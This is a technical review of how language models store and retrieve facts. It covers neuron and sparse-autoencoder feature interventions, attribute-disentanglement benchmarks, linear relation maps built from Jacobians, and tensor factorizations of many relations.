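The second experiment by Arora and colleagues is closer to factual recall. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold, and they picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying the activations in a group by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When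 they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 had a similar effect across the dataset. Changing its activation to between zero and twice its normal value was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the questions. This range is much closer to normal activation than the factors of up to 200 used in the entity-cell experiments.

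The neurons are less specific than the group names suggest. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. This fits Yona and colleagues' finding that Llama rarely has a neuron that identifies one entity. The experiment still shows that researchers can find and change the intermediate steps in answering this question without training a dictionary.

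### Tests of separating one attribute from another

If a feature represents a city's continent, changing it should change which continent the model places the city in and nothing else about the city. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL dataset to test this, with thousands of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, they might copy the feature's value from "Tokyo is a large city" into two prompts about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

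Their score is the average of two success rates, Cause and Iso. Cause is how often the target attribute changes to the other entity's value, and Iso is how often the remaining attributes stay the same. An intervention with no effect would score about 50%, because it would leave every other attribute intact. They tested Llama 2 7B on entities and prompt templates not used to train the methods.

| What they copied | New entities | New templates |
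|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Trained directions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Trained directions, with Iso in the training | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a set of directions until copying them between prompts produces the desired answers. DAS had an advantage because its training resembled the test. The selection of coordinates also resembled the test, but Huang and colleagues had to choose SAE features with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute. Even the best method could not fully separate some pairs, such as country and language.

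Chaudhary and Geiger removed this advantage by selecting every kind of unit by its effect on the answer. They tested GPT-2 Small on the country and continent of 40 cities. At layer 1, the best of four SAEs changed the country in 95% of cases but preserved the continent in only 51%. The figures were 96% and 46% for coordinates of the residual stream, and 94% and 93% for DAS directions.

The results for the SAE features and the coordinates are close to what we would expect from copying the whole vector. Copying the whole vector would almost always change the country, and would preserve the continent only if both cities were on the same one. The selection procedure copied 89% of the coordinates. Neither kind of unit did much to separate country from continent.

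Chaudhary and Geiger take the DAS result to show that the two attributes occupy separate subspaces, which a better SAE could find. But the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing, so the directions may have been fitted to those cities. Wu and colleagues raised a similar objection to the patching experiments on facts. DAS also scored lower on new entities in RAVEL, which is a reason for caution, though that result comes from a different model.

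Later tests on other tasks gave similar results. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS performed best at locating the variables a model uses, while SAE features were no better than the ordinary coordinates of hidden vectors. The tasks were arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and identifying who received an object in a sentence. Only the multiple-choice questions about school science depend much on stored facts.

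*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, on the same benchmark, methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on earlier ones. This may be because some variables do not correspond to linear directions, in which case no standard SAE could isolate them. The nonlinear methods may also be flexible enough to compute part of a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

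These negative results are compatible with the successful swaps by Deng and colleagues. Replacing China with Nigeria is supposed to change all of the country's attributes together. Changing a city's country but not its continent requires separating those two attributes, and most of the evidence suggests that current SAE features do not separate them.

### Whether features are the model's own units

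Unlike neurons, which are part of the model, features are defined by a trained dictionary, whose size the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. For example, a single feature for French cities might become separate features for Paris, Lyon and Marseille. If so, the number of features that represent a fact depends on the dictionary used.

A related problem, called absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and the model represents French cities as u and Paris as u + v. A dictionary with features u and v uses two active features for Paris, so the penalty is 2λ. In a second dictionary, the Paris feature reads along v and writes u + v, while the French feature reads along u − v and writes u. The French feature still reads 1 for other French cities, but for Paris it reads (u − v)·(u + v) = 0, so it is inactive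 and the Paris feature reconstructs the whole activation alone. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a penalty of λ for Paris instead of 2λ.

Training therefore favours a "French city" feature that does not activate for Paris. Researchers who ablated this feature would find that the model still placed Paris in France, and might wrongly conclude that the model represents Paris's country differently from Lyon's. Arora and colleagues cite splitting, absorption and reconstruction error as reasons to try neurons first.

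One reply is that dictionary size makes little practical difference. *The Knowledge Microscope* compares four dictionary sizes and finds that when the dictionary is two to eight times larger, at least 87% of active features are at the positions expected if each original feature had split in place. But the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so matching positions do not show that the features have matching meanings. Arora and colleagues provide more direct evidence for a narrower claim, finding that in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 did not significantly change how many features a verb-agreement circuit needed.

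Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that separate training runs often produce different features, and propose measuring the average correlation between matched features from two runs. With top-k SAEs they reached 0.80 on language-model activations. The choice of SAE can therefore reduce the problem considerably, but an average of 0.80 could still mean that a fifth of the features have no counterpart in the other run.

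The better reply is to use groups of features as the unit. If a larger dictionary splits the China feature into five, a method that collects features by their joint activity can still recover all five, and swapping the group should have much the same effect as swapping the original feature. Deng and colleagues' experiment supports this, since swapping groups succeeded more often than swapping single features. But nobody has yet shown that the groups stay the same across dictionaries. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders for the same model, their swaps succeeded only about 27% of the time.

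## A relation as a linear map from subject to object

When Deng and colleagues replaced China with Nigeria and kept the relation the same, the model's weights supplied the answer for Nigeria. One proposal is that, for a given relation, the weights apply the same linear function to every subject.

The idea is older than large language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. Multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "mother of" should give roughly the vector for that person's mother. The goal was to infer facts missing from the training data. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) reports that the method generalized better than any earlier one on a task about family relationships.

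In a language model, many layers of attention and MLP blocks lie between the subject's vector and the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether, for each relation, these layers together behave like multiplying the subject's vector by one matrix and adding one constant vector, even though nobody designs models to work this way.

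### Averaging the Jacobian

Let s be the residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name, after some chosen layer. Let o be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. If the wording of the relation stays fixed, o is a function of s, written F(s). Near any one subject s₀, calculus gives the approximation

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

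where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes.

Every smooth function has an approximation like this close to s₀. The hypothesis is that a single one works for all the subjects of a relation. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight subjects:

W = average of J(sᵢ)

b = average of F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ

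The relation map is βWs + b, where β is a number that makes the slope steeper.

A small example is the relation "plays the instrument" for two musicians. Suppose s and o have two numbers each and F(s₁, s₂) = (s₁², 2s₂), where the first output is the logit of "guitar" and the second is the logit of "trumpet".

| Subject vector | Output F(s) | Rows of J | F(s) − Js |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
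| (3, 1) | (9, 2) | (6, 0) and (0, 2) | (−9, 0) |
| Average | | (4, 0) and (0, 2) | (−5, 0) |

For a new musician at (2, 3), the map with β = 1 gives (4×2 − 5, 2×3) = (3, 6). The true output is (4, 6). The map gets the first number wrong, but its top answer is "trumpet", the same as the model's.

In this example β = 1 is right, because the first output rises by 8 between the two musicians and W predicts a rise of 4×2 = 8. In GPT-J, W underestimates the change. Hernandez and colleagues report four relations, for which the real change between subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the prediction. They attribute the mismatch to the rescaling of vectors inside the model, and they set β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

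### Two tests of a relation map

The first test is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the model give the same top token. Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer, and its faithfulness was still 17%.

The second test, which they call causality, uses the map backwards to edit a subject. Suppose we want the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. We take the final vector o′ from a prompt about Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and look for the change in s that would turn o into o′. If the map is accurate, that change is

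Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues add Δs to the subject's vector and count a success if "guitar" becomes the top answer.

Inverting W exactly works badly, because W stretches some directions much more than others. The stretching factors are its singular values, and the inverse divides by them. Suppose W has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0.1), and o′ − o is (8, 0.2). The exact inverse gives (2, 2), so a difference of 0.2 that may be noise counts as much as the difference of 8. A low-rank inverse uses only the largest singular values and sets the result to zero in the other directions, which here gives (2, 0). In GPT-J, where W has 4,096 rows, the best rank was between 17 and 243, depending on the relation.

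The dataset has more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, of which 26 are factual. The others concern common sense, word forms and biases, such as the gender associated with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, they found a linear map that recovers the answer for most subjects. The table gives some results for GPT-J.

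| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Native language of a person | 30 | 65% | 87% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Country of a city | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Evolved form of a Pokémon | 44 | 15% | 25% |
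| Mother of a person | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The matrix W seems to be necessary. Adding a constant vector to s without first multiplying s by W did worse, and so did applying the unembedding directly to s. The map also did worse when applied to the subject's token embedding, before the early layers had enriched it.

None of the linear methods got above 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. Hernandez and colleagues note that the worst relations mostly have people or companies as objects, and suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. The number of answers cannot be the whole explanation, since the past-tense relation has 76 and the constellation relation only 31. A failed map also doesn't rule out linear structure, because eight examples are few for estimating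 a matrix with almost 17 million entries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found a linear signal for the object's unembedding vector in the subject states of five models.

Edits succeeded more often than predictions for almost every relation. The map gave the right country for only 44% of cities, but editing with the same map changed the country for 89%. An edit can evidently work without an accurate map if it pushes s far enough in roughly the right direction. The design also favours the edits, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to make the edits succeed, and because W consists of the output's slopes with respect to s, so its strongest directions are those in which changing s affects the output most.

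They compared the edit with swapping in the other subject's whole vector, which they treat as an upper limit. The edit did about as well for the relations they plotted. This shows that Δs carries what the model needs from the other subject, but swapping the whole vector would work whether or not the later layers were linear.

### From the inverse to concept directions

The inverse of a relation map also produces directions of the kind that researchers look for with sparse autoencoders. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a concept as a relation with its object filled in, such as "located in France". They find its direction in three steps:

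1. They estimate W and b from prompts about several subjects and objects.
2. They take the object vectors o from prompts whose answer is "France", compute W†(o − b) for each, where W† is the low-rank inverse, and average the results.
3. They scale the average to length one.

The exact inverse of the map obtained from the two musicians takes the output (9, 2) to ((9 + 5)/4, 2/2) = (3.5, 1) and the output (1, 2) to (1.5, 1). Scaled to length one, the "guitar" direction is (0.96, 0.27) and the "trumpet" direction is (0.83, 0.55). The new musician at (2, 3) has a dot product of 2.7 with the "guitar" direction and 3.3 with the "trumpet" direction, so the directions classify the musician as a trumpeter, as the model does.

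Chanin and colleagues made three changes to the original method. They estimated the map only from prompts that the model answered correctly, and they took o from a layer before the last. They also averaged over all of an object's tokens instead of using only the first, which is the same for Bill Gates and the Bill of Rights. To edit a subject, they subtracted the old concept's direction and added the new one's at every layer. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. They compared their directions with those of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and with the average activation for each object.

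| Method | Llama 2 7B, classified correctly | Llama 2 7B, edited successfully | GPT-J, classified correctly | GPT-J, edited successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average activation | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The advantage in classification was not statistically significant in GPT-J, but the other advantages over the support vector machine were.

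Most of the benefit seems to come from the low rank. Performance in Llama 2 7B peaked at a rank of about 200, which discards over 95% of the matrix. W also works better when estimated from examples whose object differs from the direction's, though Chanin and colleagues do not know why. When they estimated W from a single example, the resulting directions classified 69% of subjects correctly across the dataset if the example had a different object, and only 31% if it had the same one.

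This method connects the linear-map account to the feature account, since one relation map generates a whole family of directions. However, it needs at least one example of each object, and it assumes that the model stores the fact in the subject's vector. Chanin and colleagues found that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. A correct answer about someone's father may therefore come from the surname rather than a stored fact.

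### Probes trained on the model's own answers

The Jacobian describes how the output responds to tiny changes in s, and Hernandez and colleagues' β shows that these slopes can be misleading. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) don't use the Jacobian in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They give the model a text and a question about it, and record the probabilities of a few possible answers. They then train a linear probe to predict those probabilities from a vector the model computes for the text without the question.

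Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. If the model gives "past" 80% and "present" 20%, and the probe gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09. KL divergence is a stricter test than faithfulness, under which the two would match perfectly.

Valer and colleagues tested four properties of sentences rather than facts about entities: the language, the tense, whether the sentence is an opinion, and whether it is true. Each dataset had between 8,000 and 10,000 sentences, and they kept a fifth for testing. The table gives the results for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The second column gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) for how well the probe predicted the model's top answer. For the baseline, they trained the same probe after shuffling the vectors among the sentences.

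| Property | F1 score | KL divergence | KL divergence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Opinion or fact | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The results for Gemma 2 2B were weaker. The probe predicted Gemma's top answers about tense and truth well, but the divergences were 0.23 and 0.42 respectively. For language, the F1 score was 0.62 and the divergence was 2.19. On the opinion question, Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, so there was little variation for a probe to predict.

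These probes predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. Llama was slightly worse at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the most common answer, but the probe could still predict Llama's answers.

The Jacobian method performed nearly as well as the probe only for truth. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of sentences while the Jacobian method used five, and the two methods needed different prompts.

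Rewording the question made little difference in Llama. When Valer and colleagues asked in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese what language a sentence was in, the F1 scores were 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. In Gemma they were 0.62, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.65. Changing the answer options for the truth question from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" made little difference in the middle layers, but it did matter in Gemma's early layers. Each version has its own probe because the answer tokens differ. The experiment therefore shows that the versions are about equally linear, but it doesn't show that the same map works for all of them.

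Valer and colleagues took their definition of linearity from Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, who asked whether a linear property belongs to one particular model or to every model with the same behaviour. Suppose two models give the same probabilities for every next token after every text. Logits are dot products between the final vector f and the unembedding vectors, so if the tokens are varied enough, the final vectors of the two models can differ only by an invertible matrix: f′ = Af. Now suppose a relation q is linear in the first model:

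f(s followed by q) = L f(s) + d

Multiplying both sides by A gives

f′(s followed by q) = (A L A⁻¹) f′(s) + Ad

so the relation is linear in the second model too, with a different matrix. Under suitable conditions, then, either all models with the same output probabilities have the property or none do. The argument covers only final-layer vectors, whereas most relation maps start from a middle layer.

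### Why some relations are more linear than others

Word forms give the clearest cases of a linear relation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested GPT-J on pairs such as a noun and its plural, and compared the full map with Ws, which leaves out the constant vector. The full map reached 95% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms and 61% on other relations, while Ws reached 90% and 40%. Adding a constant vector to s without using the matrix could not produce the word forms.

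For other relations, the constant accounts for much of the map's accuracy. In Llama 7B, across several languages, the full map gave the right colour for 70% of objects, the matrix alone for 19%, and s plus the constant for 45%. The constant may simply raise the logits of all colour words, while the subject's vector helps choose among them. Xia and Kalita did not test whether edits with these maps change the model's answers.

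Models may come to represent a relation linearly when its facts appear often in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects appear together in the public training data of OLMo, an open model. They fitted linear maps for 25 factual relations at eight points in training and scored each map by its success in editing. The scores had a 0.82 correlation with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

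In OLMo 7B, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. This held whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues also used a predictor trained on OLMo's maps to estimate how often objects occur in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used the model's probabilities.

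This may explain why only 44% of edits succeeded for constellations, even though OLMo 7B named the right one for 84% of stars. Each star and its constellation appeared together just 21 times on average. Frequency does not explain how the model gets those answers right, and Merullo and colleagues leave that question open. The evidence is also a correlation over 25 relations, several of which involve countries, which are common in text, and have few possible answers. Training models on text with altered frequencies would be a better test.

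*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) looks for the cause in the subject's vector. Its predictor uses no relation prompts, objects or example facts, but its scores correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of maps for 28 relations. The correlation remained after controls for the number of objects and the frequency of the answer tokens. However, Merullo and colleagues found that the frequency of the subject-object pair predicts linearity better than the frequency of the subject, which suggests that the subject's vector is not all that matters.

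### Votes from the subject and the relation

On a rival account, the subject and the relation each add to the logits of possible answers, and the model has no separate map for each relation. The subject raises the logits of everything associated with it, the relation raises the logits of every answer of the right kind, and the correct answer ends up highest because both raise it. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject might add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation might add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gains 4 in total, and the others gain 2.

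Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found evidence for this in Pythia 2.8B, with 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because each attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads, they could measure how much of its effect on a logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They found four sources of votes:

- Subject heads read the subject and promote its attributes, whatever the question. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.
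- Relation heads read the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks at the last token promote answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

These sources contributed 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the correct answer's logit. The next-ranked answers were also consistent with the account. For the Colosseum prompt, "Albania" ranked second and "Rome" third.

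A subject head is also a linear map, because its output is a fixed matrix times the subject's vector once we hold its attention weights constant. The two accounts differ in whether the matrix depends on the relation r:

| Account | Final vector |
|---|---|
| Relation map | W_r s + b_r |
| Additive account | A s + b_r |

The additive account is a special case of the relation map in which every relation has the same matrix and only the constant changes. High faithfulness on one relation is therefore compatible with both accounts. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) reports that some hidden states at the last token carry only the relation and still work when transplanted into other prompts. This finding is also compatible with both accounts, because such a state could either add votes or select a matrix.

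Researchers can tell the accounts apart by making the same change of subject in questions about two relations, such as replacing France with Italy in a question about the capital and in one about the language. On the additive account, the logit of "Rome" should rise by the same amount in both, because A(s′ − s) does not involve the relation. If each relation has its own matrix, its logit should rise more in the question about the capital. Chen, Yu and colleagues' relation-selective effect is a difference of this kind, and it was not zero in the small Qwen and Llama models they tested, which counts against a purely additive account of those models.

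In a related test on single components, Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average, this did not make Pythia 2.8B worse at naming the right sport, so the answers these heads promote do not seem to depend on the subject in that model. But in Pythia 6.9B, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone. Larger models may combine the subject and the relation before promoting an answer.

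### From predicting an answer to computing it

Even a highly faithful relation map summarizes the combined effect of many layers, and different mechanisms can produce the same map. Marconato and colleagues' result illustrates this for the final layer. If linearity there follows from a model's output probabilities, then models with the same probabilities will share it, even if they compute their answers in quite different ways.

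A relation's linear map can also recover the true answer from the subject's vector when the model gives a different one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The true answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation map to the subject's vector, the true answer came top 54% of the time.

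The edits are better evidence that the model uses this information. One map also works for new subjects, which shows that the model's response is roughly linear over the subjects tested. The need for β suggests that the response is not exactly linear, because an exactly linear F would have the same slope everywhere and β would be 1. Researchers could examine this directly by moving s in equal steps from Miles Davis's vector to Cat Stevens's and recording the final vector each time. If the computation were linear, the final vector would change by the same amount at every step. The measured slopes imply that GPT-J's output changes slowly near each subject and much faster somewhere in between, though the rescaling of vectors inside the model may account for much of the difference.

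## Many relations as one tensor

On the linear-map account, each relation has its own matrix. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. The tensor's entry at position (i, j, r) is the entry in row i and column j of W_r, the matrix for relation r. In GPT-J, i and j each run over 4,096 coordinates.

Matrices of the same size can always be stacked into a tensor, even if they have nothing in common. The tensor account also claims that the model's relations share components, so describing the whole stack takes far fewer numbers than describing each matrix separately.

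### Factorizing a database of facts

Researchers worked with such tensors long before they applied them to language models. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, and it always lacks many true ones. Link prediction is the task of inferring the missing facts from the recorded ones. For example, someone's country of birth follows from their city of birth (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016, *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*). A common approach gives each entity a vector and trains the vectors so that a formula scores true triples higher than false ones.

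The table shows three such formulas. Here s and o are the vectors for the subject and object, d is their length, and ō is the complex conjugate of o, which is o with the signs of its imaginary parts reversed.

| Method | Score | Numbers per relation | Relations it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | sᵀ R o, with R a full matrix | d² | Any, if d is large enough |
| DistMult | Σₖ rₖ sₖ oₖ | d | Symmetric ones only |
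| ComplEx | Real part of Σₖ rₖ sₖ ōₖ | d complex numbers | Any, if d is large enough |

*A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data* (Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel, 2011) introduced RESCAL. The method fills a tensor with a 1 for each recorded fact and a 0 elsewhere, then approximates the slice for each relation by A R Aᵀ, where the rows of A are the entity vectors. An entity has the same vector whether it is the subject or the object, so what the method learns about it in one role carries over to the other.

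They tested this on US presidents and vice presidents, who usually belong to the same party. They hid some people's parties, and RESCAL scored 0.78 at recovering them, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. A plain sum of outer products, which gives each entity separate vectors as subject and object, scored 0.44.

DistMult keeps only the diagonal of R. Swapping the subject and object then leaves the score unchanged, so "Singapore was born in Astrid" scores as high as "Astrid was born in Singapore". DistMult still did well on a standard benchmark. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) attributes this to the small number of asymmetric triples in the test data. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), DistMult beat the full matrix on facts from the Freebase database, where each relation had relatively few training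 examples.

Trouillon and colleagues' ComplEx method is almost as compact but can distinguish the two directions of a relation. Suppose each vector is a single complex number, with Alice = 1, Bob = i and "parent of" = i. "Alice is the parent of Bob" scores i × 1 × (−i) = 1, while "Bob is the parent of Alice" scores i × i × 1 = −1. If the relation were a real number, both sentences would get the same score, as a symmetric relation such as "married to" requires.

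Wang, Gemulla and Li proved in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2018) that RESCAL can express any set of relations if its vectors have as many numbers as there are entities, but it won't necessarily learn them well. When Trouillon and colleagues trained the methods on one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation among 30 entities, DistMult predicted only the symmetric one, as expected, but RESCAL quickly overfitted as its vectors grew longer.

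All three methods learn entity vectors specifically to fit the factorization. In a language model, the vectors already exist, and a compact tensor may or may not fit them.

### Compressing 47 relation maps

Christ and colleagues tested this on the 47 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small tensors that multiply together to give a large one. Their simpler design has a three-way core and three projection matrices, for the subject, relation and object. It builds the matrix for a relation in three steps:

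1. One projection shortens the relation's vector to a few numbers u₁, u₂, and so on.
2. These numbers are the weights in a sum of small matrices, the slices of the core: G = u₁G₁ + u₂G₂ + …
3. The other two projections, P_s and P_o, expand the result to full size: W = P_o G P_sᵀ.

Suppose the projections shorten the subject and object vectors to 50 numbers and the relation vector to eight. P_s reduces the subject's 4,096 numbers to 50, G turns these into another 50, and P_o expands those back to 4,096. The relation affects only G, which is always a mixture of the same eight matrices. The projections contain 4,096 × 108 numbers and the core 50 × 8 × 50, or about 462,000 in total. An extra coordinate fixed at 1 supplies the constant vector.

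This is a Tucker decomposition, which Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) define in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* as a core tensor with one factor matrix for each index. Nickel and colleagues describe RESCAL as a restricted version that doesn't compress the relations, since each has its own matrix R. The network by Christ and colleagues compresses the relations, so it is a stronger test of whether they share components.

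Networks with under a million parameters recovered the right object more often than maps from the Jacobian method, which averaged 41%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Christ and colleagues trained the networks directly to predict the correct objects, using many facts, while the Jacobian method used eight examples per relation and no training. The 41% is also close to what Hernandez and colleagues got in GPT-J without their scaling factor β, and well below what they got with it.

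A fairer baseline is a separate low-rank matrix for each relation, trained with the same objective. Even at rank 2, 47 of these matrices need about 770,000 numbers, because each has its own projections from and to the 4,096 coordinates. The tensor networks did better than these matrices for their size, so the relations seem to share some of the directions along which the maps read subjects and write objects. Adding a small nonlinear network to process the relation's vector made the results worse.

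Because the tensor network is trained on the correct answers, it might store the facts itself, as a powerful probe can. Christ and colleagues checked this by replacing the subject and object vectors with fixed random ones. Small networks then got almost every fact wrong, even those they were trained on, so they depend on structure in GPT-J's vectors.

The network did much less well on new subjects. Christ and colleagues extended the dataset to 79 relations and compared the network with a rule that always gives a relation's most common object. The network averaged 42% and the rule 30%. The network did better on 49 relations, equally well on eight and worse on 22. The compression result shows that one small tensor can fit many relations at once, but for a sizeable minority of them the tensor learned nothing useful about new subjects.

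The meaning of the shared components is also unclear. Like the residual stream, the shortened vectors have no privileged basis, because the core could reverse any rotation of them. Tarasov and colleagues warn that the factors of a decomposition do not automatically correspond to meaningful properties.

### One relation's map on another's subjects

To find out what the relations have in common, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, which they call cross-evaluation. For example, they might apply the map for "landmark in country" to foods and count how often it gives the food's country of origin. If each map represented only its own relation, it should fail on the others.

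Many maps made for one relation also worked on others. Three relations link a personality trait, a university degree or an occupation to a gender, and their maps were interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 65% in any combination. The occupation map did better on personality traits than the map made for them. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, although both were right only about 30% of the time. Other groups of maps formed around countries and antonyms, and a similar pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

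Some groups had nothing to do with meaning. The map from a computer chip to its manufacturer and the map from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after belonged to the same group, because both mostly copy part of the subject's name. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for turning an adjective into its superlative, probably because "smallest" begins with the same token as "small".

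Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of", instead of representing specific relations. If they are right, a successful map for "landmark in country" shows that we can read a country from the landmark's vector, but not that the model has a separate function for that relation. This also weakens the argument from faithfulness, since a map can predict correct answers without distinguishing its relation from other relations that have the same type of answer.

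This conclusion has three limits. First, Christ and colleagues built the extended dataset to contain overlapping relations. Among the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on most others. The networks could still compress those maps, so overlap in meaning cannot be the only reason compression works.

Second, the properties are not always the ones a person would choose. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles and one for names, and the relations about age had almost nothing in common.

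Third, the relations that share a map mostly have different kinds of subjects. A landmark and a food each have one obvious country, so a map that extracts "country of" works for both. Astrid, who was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, would be a harder test, because the same map would give one answer for both her country of birth and her country of residence, and get one wrong. The dataset's relations for a country's capital and its largest city allow such a test, using countries where the two differ.

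Cross-evaluation also doesn't settle the dispute between separate maps and the additive account. On the additive account, two relations with the same type of answer would have similar constants, so their maps would be interchangeable too.

### Building a map for a new relation

A tensor network can produce a matrix for any relation vector, including one absent from its training data. If relations were mixtures of a few shared components, the network might be able to produce the right matrix for a new relation from its vector alone.

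Christ and colleagues tried this with 20 of the 79 relations. The network beat the most-common-answer rule on 15 of them and the Jacobian map on 12. But it succeeded only when a training relation was so similar that its map would have worked just as well, so the network had learned to pick an existing map rather than build a new one.

The network did much better on arithmetic. The researchers defined 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", and trained the network on three quarters of them. It averaged 96% on the rest. The same number has different answers under different relations (13 plus 6 is 19, but 13 minus 3 is 10), so the network could not succeed here by extracting one fixed property of the subject. When the researchers replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorize its training examples but did far worse on new pairs of subjects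 and objects.

Arithmetic relations form a regular series, unlike "capital", "currency" and "mother". The result shows that a language model's vectors can support a general tensor for some families of relations, but the evidence that they can do so for ordinary facts is weak.

### Scoring a pair with one matrix

A relation map takes a subject and produces an object, so it works in only one direction. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a matrix M to score a pair instead, with the same formula as RESCAL:

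f(s, o) = sᵀ M o

The formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in s and in o separately. Because sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, the transpose of M scores the inverse relation. For example, let Emily be (1, 0) and Curtis be (0, 1), and let the matrix for "husband" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Curtis then scores 1 as Emily's husband, and Emily scores 0 as Curtis's husband. With the transpose, whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0), Emily scores 1 as Curtis's wife.

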